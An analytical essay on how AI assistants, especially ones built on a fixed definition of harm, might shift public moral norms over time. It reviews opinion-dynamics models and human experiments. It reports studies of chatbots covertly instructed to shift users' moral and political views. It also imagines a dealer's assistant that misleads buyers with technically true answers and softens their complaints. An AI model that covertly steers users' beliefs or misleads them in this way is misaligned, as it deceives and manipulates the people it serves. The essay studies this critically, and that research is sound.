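*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, adds two things to these models: assistants that learn from their users, and experience that does not come from other people's opinions. Three quantities describe each user's situation:

- V, the user's values.
- M, the assistant's model of those values.
- E, the values that would serve the user best in current conditions.

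The user's values change at each step under four influences, the last of which is a little random noise:

change in V = w_soc × (mean of contacts − V) + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V) + noise.

The assistant meanwhile updates its model of the user:

change in M = λ × (V − M).

α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how fast people learn from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant learns from the user. By default, α and λ are 0.1, while w and w_soc are 0.05. The simulations usually have 1,000 user-assistant pairs.

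When conditions change, the assistant slows the user's adaptation because its model describes the user's past. If E drifts at a constant speed, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind it. With the default values this is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. Theorem 4.1 of the paper covers the combined error of the user and the assistant, because users also delegate tasks to their assistants. It proves that this error increases with α, so any fixed positive strength of influence makes the error larger than it would be with no influence.

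The assistant trails the user by 1/λ, or 10 steps, whatever the value of α. A user who judges the assistant by how well it matches her values therefore cannot tell how far it is holding her back, and neither can a developer who measures only user satisfaction.

The researchers also tested sudden changes by moving E by 1.5 in one step and following two populations over a run of 150 steps. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new E and kept using their assistants because the assistants still matched them. The paper presents this as a form of value lock-in, but that seems too strong, because it also proves that any such displacement eventually dies away in this model. Its equations imply that the slowest part of the recovery has a half-life of 14 steps without AI influence, 32 with α = 0.1 and 89 with α = 0.5. If conditions stay constant, a longer run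 should show the strongly influenced users recovering too.

In a static world, such an assistant therefore does no lasting damage. Its model catches up with the user, M − V shrinks to zero, and the user's values settle where they would have settled without the assistant. The paper proposes weakening the assistant's influence whenever users fall behind, but weakening it matters only while conditions are changing.

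A fixed constitution has a different effect. In an appendix, the researchers add a set of values C, which the developer chooses and never revises. The assistant's model is now under two pulls, towards the user with strength λ and towards C with strength w_const. It settles between them, and the resulting pull on the user is

a × (C − V), where a = α × w_const / (λ + w_const).

If the two pulls on the assistant are equally strong, a is half of α. If the assistant ignores its user's values, a equals α. In both cases the pull lasts as long as V differs from C, because C is fixed. A fixed constitution therefore shifts people's values permanently, even if nothing else changes, whereas a learning assistant only delays changes in those values.

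The appendix illustrates this with two groups whose own circumstances favour opposite values, +1 and −1, under a neutral constitution of 0. The groups settle at ±w/(w + a + 2w_soc), which is ±0.33 when w = 0.05, a = 0.1 and the groups have no contact. The mean across the population is 0 throughout, so an auditor who compared it with the constitution would find perfect agreement every year, even as two thirds of the difference between the groups disappeared.

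### Where opinion comes to rest

The paper does not work out the case where members of the public agree with each other but disagree with the constitution. It does not report the results in this part, which are derived from its equations.

If everyone has the same experience and faces the same constitution, social influence cancels out, because people are pulling each other towards a mean they already share. Opinion stops moving when the pull of experience balances the pull of the constitution, w × (E − V) + a × (C − V) = 0. Solving for V gives the resting point:

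V = (w × E + a × C) / (w + a).

In the paper, E is the best set of values for current conditions. For the dealer's assistant, E can simply be the verdict people would reach from their own experience, whether or not it is right. If E is 0.8, C is 0, w is 0.05 and a is 0.1, the resting point is 0.27. At that point two thirds of the disagreement has gone. Most of it goes early, because the distance to the resting point halves every four or five steps.

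The share of the disagreement that remains is w/(w + a), whatever the definition. If C were 1, opinion would settle at 0.93 and the original disagreement of 0.2 would also shrink by two thirds. The influence strength *e* from the last section corresponds to a/(w + a), which is 0.67 here. Even an assistant with a weak pull can have a large *e* if the pull of experience is even weaker.

People also increasingly learn about the world through AI. The paper calls this *epistemic filtering* and uses φ for the share of experience that reaches the user through the assistant. Suppose the buyer with the broken gearbox asks the assistant what went wrong, and it replies, truthfully, that gearboxes of that age often fail. Her understanding of her own experience then comes from the assistant. Filtering weakens the pull of experience from w to (1 − φ)w and strengthens the assistant's pull from α to α +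 φw. If the assistant's values never move from C, the resting point falls from 0.27 to 0.13 when half of all experience is filtered, and to 0 when all of it is.

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people's first view acts as an anchor, which can also weaken from one generation to the next. The DeepMind model has no births or deaths, an acknowledged limitation that restricts it to changes within a generation. Suppose that people settle at one third of their first view plus two thirds of the definition, and that each generation's first view is the settled view of the one before. If the definition is 0 and opinion starts at 0.8, the settled view is 0.27 in the first generation, 0.09 in the second and 0.03 in the third. The original view is nearly gone after three generations, even though each gives its own first view the same weight.

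### When experience itself follows opinion

So far we have assumed that E doesn't depend on what the public thinks, which is often unrealistic. If buyers grow tolerant of misleading truths, fewer of them complain, regulators bring fewer cases, and more dealers use such statements. Later buyers then learn from experience that dealers normally sell cars this way.

The DeepMind paper handles this by letting E move towards the population's average values at a rate κ, which it calls institutional responsiveness, while outside forces such as new technology also push it along. With assistants that learn from their users, the result is what the authors call *double stagnation*. The assistants slow down the users, whose slower change then slows down the institutions. If outside forces alone would move E at speed v, it actually moves at

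v / (1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ)).

With κ = 0.01 and the default values, E moves at 71% of v, compared with 83% if the assistants have no influence. With κ = 0.05, the figures are 33% and 50%. Much of the slowdown would therefore happen without AI, because institutions wait for a public that takes time to learn. The model treats E as the right target, so it counts all slowing as a loss. But the paper notes that anchoring people to older values might protect them if conditions were drifting towards something harmful, such as weaker human rights.

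Double stagnation slows change but does not determine where it leads. The paper treats its two extensions separately, but combining them shows what a fixed constitution, C, does in this setting. Suppose experience, E, follows public opinion, V, and nothing outside pushes it. E then stops moving only when it equals V. At that point experience no longer pulls on V, so V can stop moving only when it equals C. The only resting point is therefore where E and V both equal C. Measured disagreement goes to zero, and so does the difference between the constitution and anything people could learn from experience.

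With κ = 0.01, w = 0.05 and a = 0.1, opinion drops from 0.8 to about 0.24 within the first 30 steps. It then keeps falling more slowly, with the remaining gap halving about every 106 steps. An auditor who checked after 30 steps might easily conclude, wrongly, that opinion had nearly settled and that experience had preserved part of the original view.

Intermediate cases are probably the most realistic. For example, part of people's experience might stay at 0.8 whatever the public thinks, as the cost of a new gearbox would, while the rest follows opinion.

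| People's own experience | Where opinion settles |
|---|---|
| All stays at 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Half stays at 0.8, half follows opinion | 0.16 |
| A tenth stays at 0.8, the rest follows opinion | 0.04 |
| All follows opinion | 0 |

Whether capture is partial or complete therefore depends on the independent anchor. Even a small anchor prevents complete capture, although at 0.04 the difference might be too small for a survey to detect. The assistant's strength mostly determines how far and how fast opinion moves toward that outcome.

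These results all assume that influence pulls harder the further someone's view is from the source's. Real people may do the opposite and ignore a source that seems unreasonable to them. The paper describes a variant called *bounded confidence*, in which people are influenced only by other people whose views are within some distance of their own. If the same applied to the assistant, and the distance were 0.5, a public at 0.8 would ignore a definition of 0 but could still be drawn towards a definition of 0.4. The resting-point formula is therefore more plausible for definitions that are somewhat wrong than for ones that most users find absurd.

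### Counting the same evidence twice

In the models above, the original view disappears because people keep adjusting to a source that never adjusts to them. In the loop Qiu and colleagues describe, lock-in happens instead because people and an AI repeatedly count the same evidence. Their *trust matrix* is a table of how much each member of a group relies on every other member's stated certainty. An entry of 0 means a member ignores the other's belief, and 1 means the member trusts it as much as their own.

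The threshold for lock-in is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. (λ₁ has the same role as the assistant's learning rate λ in the DeepMind model, but it is a different quantity.) Each time evidence travels from the people to the AI and back, its total weight is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, old evidence gains weight exponentially while new measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so early errors persist. If it is below 1, repeated evidence loses weight with each round trip and the group finds the truth.

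The change at the threshold of 1 is abrupt. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of several values. The group's beliefs converged to the truth at 0.9 and to a false value in every run at 1.1. At exactly 1, the beliefs still tended towards the truth, but the group became overconfident. The researchers note that a large group does not guarantee lock-in, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

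A fixed definition sets λ₁ to zero, which rules out this route. Whether people still move towards that definition depends on how much old evidence counts, and the two models treat this differently. In the DeepMind model, each step's influence acts on current values, and the effect of earlier steps fades. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people accumulate measurements, so a thousand old measurements outweigh a new one.

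In the second model, suppose a user's experience points to 0.8, the fixed definition is 0, and she gives the definition as much weight as ten experiences of her own. Her estimate is 0.4 after ten experiences and 0.72 after ninety, and it keeps approaching 0.8 because her experience accumulates while the definition's weight stays the same. But if she treats every conversation with the assistant as new evidence, and has two conversations for every experience, both kinds of evidence grow together and her estimate settles at 0.27. This matches the resting point in the DeepMind model, where the assistant's pull is also twice that of experience.

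So the pull of a fixed source is permanent only if people mistake repetition for confirmation or forget what they learned before. A perfectly careful user would realise that the thousandth answer from the same rulebook adds no information to the first. That much care seems a lot to ask of people who talk to an assistant every day about other things.

Freezing a system can even look like an advantage. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend DeGroot averaging with an AI that retrains on the public's beliefs and feeds a summary back. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting people's beliefs in the training data reliably improve what the public learns, even when nobody knows exactly how society is connected. If it updates too fast, no weighting does, because the AI keeps absorbing beliefs it has already shaped.

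Their theorems cover AI that updates at least a little. If the AI never updates, however, their equations make it a stubborn agent, and everyone converges to its first output. In their model, that output is a weighted average of what people believed before the AI arrived. With equal weights, it is the best estimate possible from the available evidence, and freezing it would do no harm as long as the world stayed the same. But the dealer's assistant has a definition of 0, while the public started at 0.8, so it would freeze something the public never believed. How the developers arrive at the definition therefore matters at least as much as whether they later revise it.

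Acemoglu and colleagues also find that replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one topic. This counts against using a single definition of harm for everyone, even if that definition is well informed.

### Evidence from simulated and real users

Qiu and colleagues also tested their hypothesis on simulated people. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions on four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. On all four topics, including one on which opinions had initially formed two separate clusters, opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9.

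This shows that the mechanism can work in language, not only in the simplified equations. But language models are doubtful stand-ins for people. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) reports that *DEBATE*, a benchmark built from human group discussions on more than a hundred topics, shows groups of role-playing models converging more than human groups do. The simulated consensus may therefore come partly from the models' own tendency to converge.

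Language models may also underestimate the effect of a fixed source. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) made up to 10% of a simulated population stubborn. In models of human opinion, a committed minority like this usually draws everyone else towards its view. Here it shifted the final mean opinion by at most 0.15 and mainly prevented agreement. In the smallest model tested, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. The final opinion depended mostly on the model's own drift and the wording of the prompts. Simulations of this kind therefore can't settle whether a fixed definition of harm would draw a human public towards it.

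Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 167,062 users' conversations with ChatGPT over about a year. They sorted the concepts in these conversations into a tree, from specific to general, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. Their main analysis covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

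Over the whole period, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. The clearest pattern came when the site switched to a newer version of a model. This happened three times in the usable data, and each time the trend in diversity turned downwards on the main measure. On one alternative measure, the trend turned upwards after one of the switches, but the change was not quite statistically significant. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and each user's identity. All six versions of this analysis linked new releases to lower diversity, but only two of the links were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occur.

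Even a clear result would be weak evidence about fixed definitions. Users may bring up a narrower range of moral topics without changing their minds about any of them, or they may move some kinds of task to a different model. The study also tests for changes when a new version arrives, but a fixed definition has no new versions.

### Quantities nobody has measured

The DeepMind researchers chose their default values without fitting them to data, so the figures of 0.27, 0.13 and 106 steps illustrate the equations and do not forecast anything. A forecast would need several quantities that nobody has measured for a moral norm and a widely used assistant:

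- **The pull of the assistant relative to that of experience.** Only the ratio of a to w affects the resting point. Experiments on the Friedkin–Johnsen model concern discussions in small groups, and Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how far AI shifts texts, not how far the texts shift their readers.
- **The filtered share of experience, φ.** Usage statistics count conversations, but φ also depends on how often people interpret an event through the assistant after it has happened to them.
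- **Institutional responsiveness, κ,** and how much of people's experience stays independent of public opinion. The cost of a gearbox is easy to observe, but many harms depend on how other people react to them.
- **The length of a step.** If a step is a day, a half-life of 106 steps is about three and a half months. If it is a year, it is longer than a human life.
- **Whether repetition counts as evidence.** If people discount a source they have already heard, accumulated experience can outweigh a fixed definition without any change to the assistant.

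The ratio of a to w may be the easiest to estimate, since researchers can vary people's contact with an assistant and track their judgements. It also has a large effect on where opinion settles. If the two default values were swapped, so that experience pulled twice as hard as the assistant, opinion would settle at 0.53 instead of 0.27.

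## How contact with a technology changes what people call harmful

Nobody has yet tracked what people consider harmful over years of contact with a system built around a fixed definition of harm. The second step of the lock-in argument is that using such systems moves public norms towards the definition. The evidence for this step comes from shorter studies of people who watched what others did, drove near automated cars, or talked and wrote with a chatbot, and from historical cases in which a machine led people to rethink what counts as harm.

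### Treating common behaviour as acceptable

People tend to judge a behaviour more kindly when many others do it. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, tested this mental shortcut in nine experiments. The setting was a public goods game, in which players either keep their money or put it into a pot that benefits everyone (Karolinska Institutet, 2017). The experimenters varied how common selfish and generous choices were. After each round, participants rated the choices, and they rated both kinds as more moral and less deserving of punishment when they were common. They also judged common behaviour faster, which may mean they gave it less thought.

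Lindstrom and colleagues then simulated a population in which everyone judges a practice by how common it is. Its norms held steady for a time and then changed suddenly. If real norms behave like this, the smooth curves in the last section are misleading, and an auditor could find no change for years before a practice quickly became acceptable.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Across 150 everyday behaviours, each set in a particular situation, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common people think a behaviour is and how appropriate they find it. Some of this very high correlation must come from people avoiding what they consider inappropriate. Experiments show the direction of cause better. In one that *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members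 of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained why in terms of what is allowed.

Adults do something similar with moral questions, though not equally for all of them. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, ran six studies with 2,671 people. Participants first judged a behaviour, then learned that either 20% or 80% of people did it, and then judged it again. They became more approving when they heard 80% and less approving when they heard 20%. Three differences within these results matter for a fixed definition of harm:

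- The 80% figure changed judgements more than the 20% figure did.
- People revised their beliefs about what others consider moral more than their own moral judgements.
- They revised their judgements more for fairness and social conventions than for behaviour that harms someone.

The first difference makes the lock-in argument stronger for permissive definitions, which let a practice spread, than for strict ones, which make it rare. If a practice becoming common changes people's views more than its becoming rare, the dealer's assistant should pull the public from 0.8 towards 0 more easily than a stricter assistant would pull it towards 1. The second difference suggests that the wording of a survey matters a lot, because a question about what most people would accept might register a change well before a question about what the respondent thinks is wrong.

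The third difference is reassuring for anyone worried about violence or injury, but it's less clear how it applies to the car dealer. Misleading a buyer harms her by costing her money, but many people would probably call it unfair first. What people count as harm may also change. In five studies and a supplementary one with 2,562 Americans in total, Law, Wu and Capozzoli found that people judged disapproved acts less harshly when the acts were common. How common and how approved an act was also predicted how harmful people thought it was. If a practice spreads, people may therefore stop seeing it as harmful, and the norm against it would then lose the protection that harm norms seem to have.

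Law and colleagues' participants found good behaviour more praiseworthy when it was rare, which conflicts with Lindstrom and colleagues' findings. This doesn't affect the dealer's case, because people start out disapproving of misleading truths, and both sets of experiments predict that people will mind such truths less as they become more common.

There are two reasons to think the effect would be weaker for the assistant than in these experiments. First, the researchers told participants how common a behaviour was or let them watch it, whereas a buyer who goes home believing the gearbox is fine doesn't know she has been told a misleading truth. Every dealership in the country could use the practice and it could still seem rare. Second, the people most likely to notice it are those who work with the assistant every day and buyers whose cars break down, and those buyers are also the least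 likely to forgive it.

The other reason is that the experiments concern what people do, and it isn't obvious that a machine's behavior is also evidence of what is acceptable. If ten thousand salespeople give evasive answers, each has decided that this is tolerable, which is at least weak evidence that it is, whereas the answers from ten thousand copies of one assistant reflect a single decision by its developers. Users may still mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

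Visible dissent can also slow the process. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) used 135 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were, saw how a group had judged the case, then answered again. Those in the minority weakened their view less often if their own side was at least as certain as the majority. Buyers who think the assistant misleads people may therefore keep that view longer if they can find others who are equally sure of it, for example on a complaints site.

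### Drivers near automated cars

Automated vehicles are a useful comparison because they follow a written rule about safe distances without presenting arguments for it. Vehicles in a *platoon* communicate with one another and can brake almost together, so engineers consider gaps of a fraction of a second safe for them. Human drivers react much more slowly and need a larger gap.

In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy and colleagues (2014) had 42 people drive beside automated platoons in a simulator. When the platoons kept gaps of 0.3 seconds, participants followed the car ahead of them more closely, and spent more time less than a second behind it, than when the platoons kept wider gaps. The effect didn't carry over from one condition to the next, which suggests that it wears off quickly. In *Carryover effects of highly automated convoy driving on subsequent manual driving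 performance*, Skottke and colleagues (2014) found that people who had been driven in an automated convoy at short distances kept smaller gaps after taking back control than people who had driven manually throughout.

Evidence from real traffic is harder to interpret. *Characterizing car-following behaviors of human drivers when following automated vehicles* (Wen, Cui and Jian, 2022) compared recordings of people driving behind automated cars and behind human-driven ones. Drivers left shorter time gaps behind the automated cars but followed them more smoothly. They may have been adjusting sensibly to cars they found easier to predict, rather than copying how those cars drive.

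All three results concern behaviour, which can differ from what people call harmful. Someone who comes to drive within a second of the car ahead may still call that dangerous if asked, just as many people who speed think speeding is wrong. So the studies support only part of the second step: a machine's rule can spread to people it wasn't written for, and for whom it may be unsafe.

The human staff at the dealership are like the drivers beside the platoon. They hear the assistant answer a question about the gearbox with a fact about the inspection, and they may start to do the same, even if they would still rate the practice at 0.8. If enough of them do, misleading truths become common among people as well as machines, which would remove one of the doubts about whether the "common is moral" heuristic applies.

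### The ventilator and the definition of death

A technology can also change norms by creating situations that the old rules did not anticipate. Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors declared people dead when their heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. Brain function ended at about the same time, so nobody had to decide which mattered. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible to keep oxygen flowing, and the heart beating, in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working.

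In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat the permanent loss of brain function as death. By the old criterion, a patient in this condition was alive, and a surgeon who removed the heart for a transplant would be killing someone. The committee's reasons were that such patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old criterion was causing controversy over organs for transplantation. Brain death later entered American law, and an operation that would have counted as a killing became an ordinary part of medicine.

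The ventilator is one of the clearest historical cases of a machine changing what people call harmful. It shows very little drift, because doctors, lawyers and legislators argued in public about the question it raised. The demand for organs also contributed to the change, since without it there would have been less need to settle the matter.

Some philosophers reply that technology always affects morality through concepts. A machine presents people with a new situation, and the ideas they already have determine what they make of it. Brain death fits this view well. Japanese hospitals had the same ventilators as hospitals elsewhere, but Japanese law did not allow doctors to take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997, and at first required the donor's written consent. New Jersey lets people reject the brain-death criterion on religious grounds. These differences would be hard to explain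 if the ventilator had determined the norm.

The reply weakens the general claim that technology changes morality in a predictable direction, but it is less reassuring about a verified system. Unlike a ventilator, which includes no definition of death, the dealer's assistant has a definition of deception built in and is advertised as never deceiving. When people wonder what to make of its evasive answers, they already have the developers' concept of deception to use, and they have to come up with any alternative themselves.

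A definition fixed too early can also prevent useful change. Suppose hospitals in 1950 had used a system proven never to contribute to a death, with death defined as the end of the heartbeat. It would have refused to assist with any transplant from a brain-dead donor, and its refusals would have been correct by its definition. To get brain death accepted, the Harvard committee would have needed to have the proof revised as well as persuade doctors.

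New technology also often changes what people expect of each other. Email and smartphones led many employers to expect replies in the evening, which had been unreasonable to ask of someone who had gone home. Once every buyer can question an assistant for as long as she likes, people may expect her to notice when an answer dodges the question and to ask again. If she doesn't, they may blame her for the broken gearbox. The public would then rate misleading truths as less harmful, even if nobody had changed their mind about honesty in general. Buyers might also stop wanting candour that they no longer expect to get, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

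But these changes could equally favour the buyer. The industrial sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealerships around the time sales moved online. In the showroom, salespeople often lied to customers and invented reasons to hurry. Once customers could compare prices and end an awkward negotiation by hanging up, salespeople became more honest. An assistant that worked for buyers and looked up repair records might make sellers' misleading answers riskier and less excusable. Whether the technology raises or lowers the rating of 0.8 therefore depends partly on whom it serves, which the definition of deception does not specify.

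### Chatbots that try to change people's minds

The most direct evidence about AI comes from conversations with chatbots. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, found that chatbots could shift moral judgements for two weeks. Its 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After four of the ratings, participants spent five minutes discussing the scenario with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, without revealing its aim. After the other four ratings, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

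Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of scenarios that the chatbot tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but that analysis includes only 26 people because the others had rated no scenario low enough. On the 0 to 1 scale in the dealer's example, the shift towards leniency is about 0.06 at first and 0.08 later. One such conversation would move the public from 0.8 to about 0.74.

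Five minutes of thinking about a scenario might also explain the change in ratings. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and thinking might move them the same way, since people often find complications they missed at first. A neutral conversation about the same scenario would have tested this, but the control conversations were about something else. The evidence that the effect lasted is also a little weaker than it looks, because control ratings that had started above 5 fell over the two weeks as well, which narrowed the difference between persuaded and unpersuaded judgements.

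Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That inference seems too quick, because someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader. A more useful finding is that there was no consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted. If the same held for the dealer, people might call misleading truths less wrong and still want regulators to fine him. An audit that asked about both wrongness and punishment would then find more disagreement with the definition than one that asked only about wrongness.

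Another experiment suggests that it is easier to make people less sure of their views than more sure. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried to either strengthen or weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. The chatbot reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that it could make them more confident. This doesn't contradict the Hong Kong results, because confidence is different from position. It is another reason to expect more movement away from a firm public verdict like 0.8 than towards an even firmer one.

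*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment much larger and longer than either of these. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

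Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval: −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it 21 points. The researchers also combined three questions into an index and measured shifts in standard deviations, which compare the size of a change with how much people's answers vary.

| What people experienced | Shift in standard deviations |
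|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| The same, estimated for people who received an argument because of it | 0.068 |
| The same, for people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

The covert chatbot found an opening to raise the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks just a third of its users had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% of the covert chatbot's users still never encountered it. The lack of openings can't fully explain the chatbot's smaller effect, because people who did receive an argument changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest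 third, but they were no more persuaded.

The chatbots argued in both directions, which matters for the second step of the lock-in argument. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income against it and opponents towards it. Whichever side is right, some people moved away from the right position, so the influence didn't depend on the position's merit. This is the clearest evidence for the clause "whether or not the definition is right", although it concerns a policy and an AI that was trying to persuade.

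The dealer's assistant would not have the same trouble finding openings, since every question about a car's faults gives it a chance to mislead. But its answers don't argue that misleading people is acceptable. The covert chatbot at least argued for something, in a median of 54 words per conversation that mentioned basic income. If that much explicit argument barely moves people, answers with no argument might well move them less.

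Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that steers its users too hard could therefore lose them. But that risk might not limit persuasion by an assistant that just follows its definition of harm, because users have no hidden agenda to detect and so have less reason to leave.

### Whether small shifts add up

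The lock-in argument concerns years, so even a very small effect could matter if it accumulates. The covert arguments moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is about 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Purely as an illustration, if the dealer's assistant had the same effect on a public at 0.8, it would close about 1.6% of the distance to 0 in eight weeks. If it kept closing the same share of the remaining distance every eight weeks, and nothing pulled people back, opinion would fall by roughly 10% a year and reach 0.29 after ten years.

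The result is very different if the shifts fade. In a separate test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. The favourable presentation moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the assistant's influence faded at that rate, new shifts and fading would soon balance, and public opinion would settle at about 0.78 within a few months and stay there even after ten years of exposure.

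The evidence leans towards these effects fading. Weekly surveys found no sign that the effect of covert argument grew over time. It looked larger among people who had recently had a conversation that gave the chatbot a chance to argue: 0.099 standard deviations for conversations within the past day and 0.059 within the past week, compared with 0.034 overall. These groups used the chatbot differently, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Velez and colleagues had also planned a survey four weeks after the experiment, but dropped it because the first effect was so small. However, the changes that Teng and colleagues measured showed no decline after two weeks, whereas in earlier work they cite, conformity to other people's opinions lasted three days at most.

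Fading helps less if exposure never stops and institutions change in the meantime. A shift of 0.02 would barely change how regulators treat the dealer. But if true but misleading statements became so common that people stopped complaining, buyers' own experience would change too, and opinion could keep falling for the reasons given in the last section.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People also use AI to help them write, and in doing so they partly persuade themselves. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about social questions while an assistant offered to complete their sentences. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The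 suggestions favoured one side, and a survey afterwards found that participants' own attitudes had moved towards it.

Participants didn't notice that their opinions had changed. Explaining the assistant's bias to them, before or after the task, also made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This is discouraging for proposals to address norm feedback through labelling. A notice on the dealer's website explaining how the assistant defines deception might not reduce the assistant's influence.

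*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen. Writers made their own choices, accepting only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant had already selected which ideas they would see, and they never got to consider the ones it left out. The researchers stress that this part of their work doesn't establish causes, and that their strongest conclusions apply to assistants that offer opinions.

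A definition could filter ideas in the same way without anyone giving the assistant an opinion. Suppose the buyer with the broken gearbox asks it to help her write a complaint. Its definition doesn't count what happened to her as deception, so it never suggests "the dealer deceived me". It suggests that the dealer "could have been clearer" and that she "would have appreciated more detail". She agrees with both and sends a complaint about poor communication. If the writing experiments are a guide, her view of what happened may soften. Even if it doesn't, the regulator receives one fewer report of deception.

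The writing experiments also suggest that the "invisible neighbor" model from the last section may understate the total effect, because it includes the AI's influence on people who read edited messages but not on those who write them.

### Exposure without persuasion

The dealer's assistant does not argue or offer opinions about honesty, and almost none of the experiments above tested an AI like that. The closest experiments come from research on perception. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at groups of twelve faces and judged whether the faces were, on the whole, more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI trained to be biased, with no explanation, and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Over time,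 their judgements became more biased too.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images for a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a system that made consistent mistakes. When they later worked without it, they made the same kind of mistakes. So a system can change how people judge without giving them reasons, if they see its answers and assume it is reliable. A certificate of verified safety would encourage that assumption.

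These tasks have correct answers, and people have good reason to defer to a machine that seems better at finding them. It is less clear that they would defer on whether it is wrong to mislead a buyer. The AI in these experiments also gave an explicit verdict every time, whereas the dealer's assistant uses misleading truths without ever giving a verdict on them. It leaves people to infer that these truths are not deceptive, since the assistant is certified never to deceive.

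Repetition might matter even without that inference. Psychologists have found that people judge a wrongdoing less harshly after reading about it several times, possibly because it angers them less each time. But people have to recognise a wrongdoing to get used to it. Drivers can see how close an automated car is to the one in front, while many of the dealer's customers will never find out about the gearbox repair in April.

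## Definitions of harm that refer to normal practice

Many definitions of harm count an act as harmful only if it leaves someone worse off than some normal or default outcome, the *baseline*. These definitions are less stable than the dealer's definition of deception, which will mean the same thing in ten years however much opinion changes. If the baseline is whatever people usually get, a system with enough users helps to set it. Its developers can then prove every new version harmless under the same wording, even though that wording has come to require less.

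### Harm as falling below a default

On a simple definition, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. This covers too much. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with such cases by adding a default. They give every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and assume a default utility, d. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

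- The outcome has a utility below d.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. Their definition of causation also covers cases where something else would have done the same damage a moment later.

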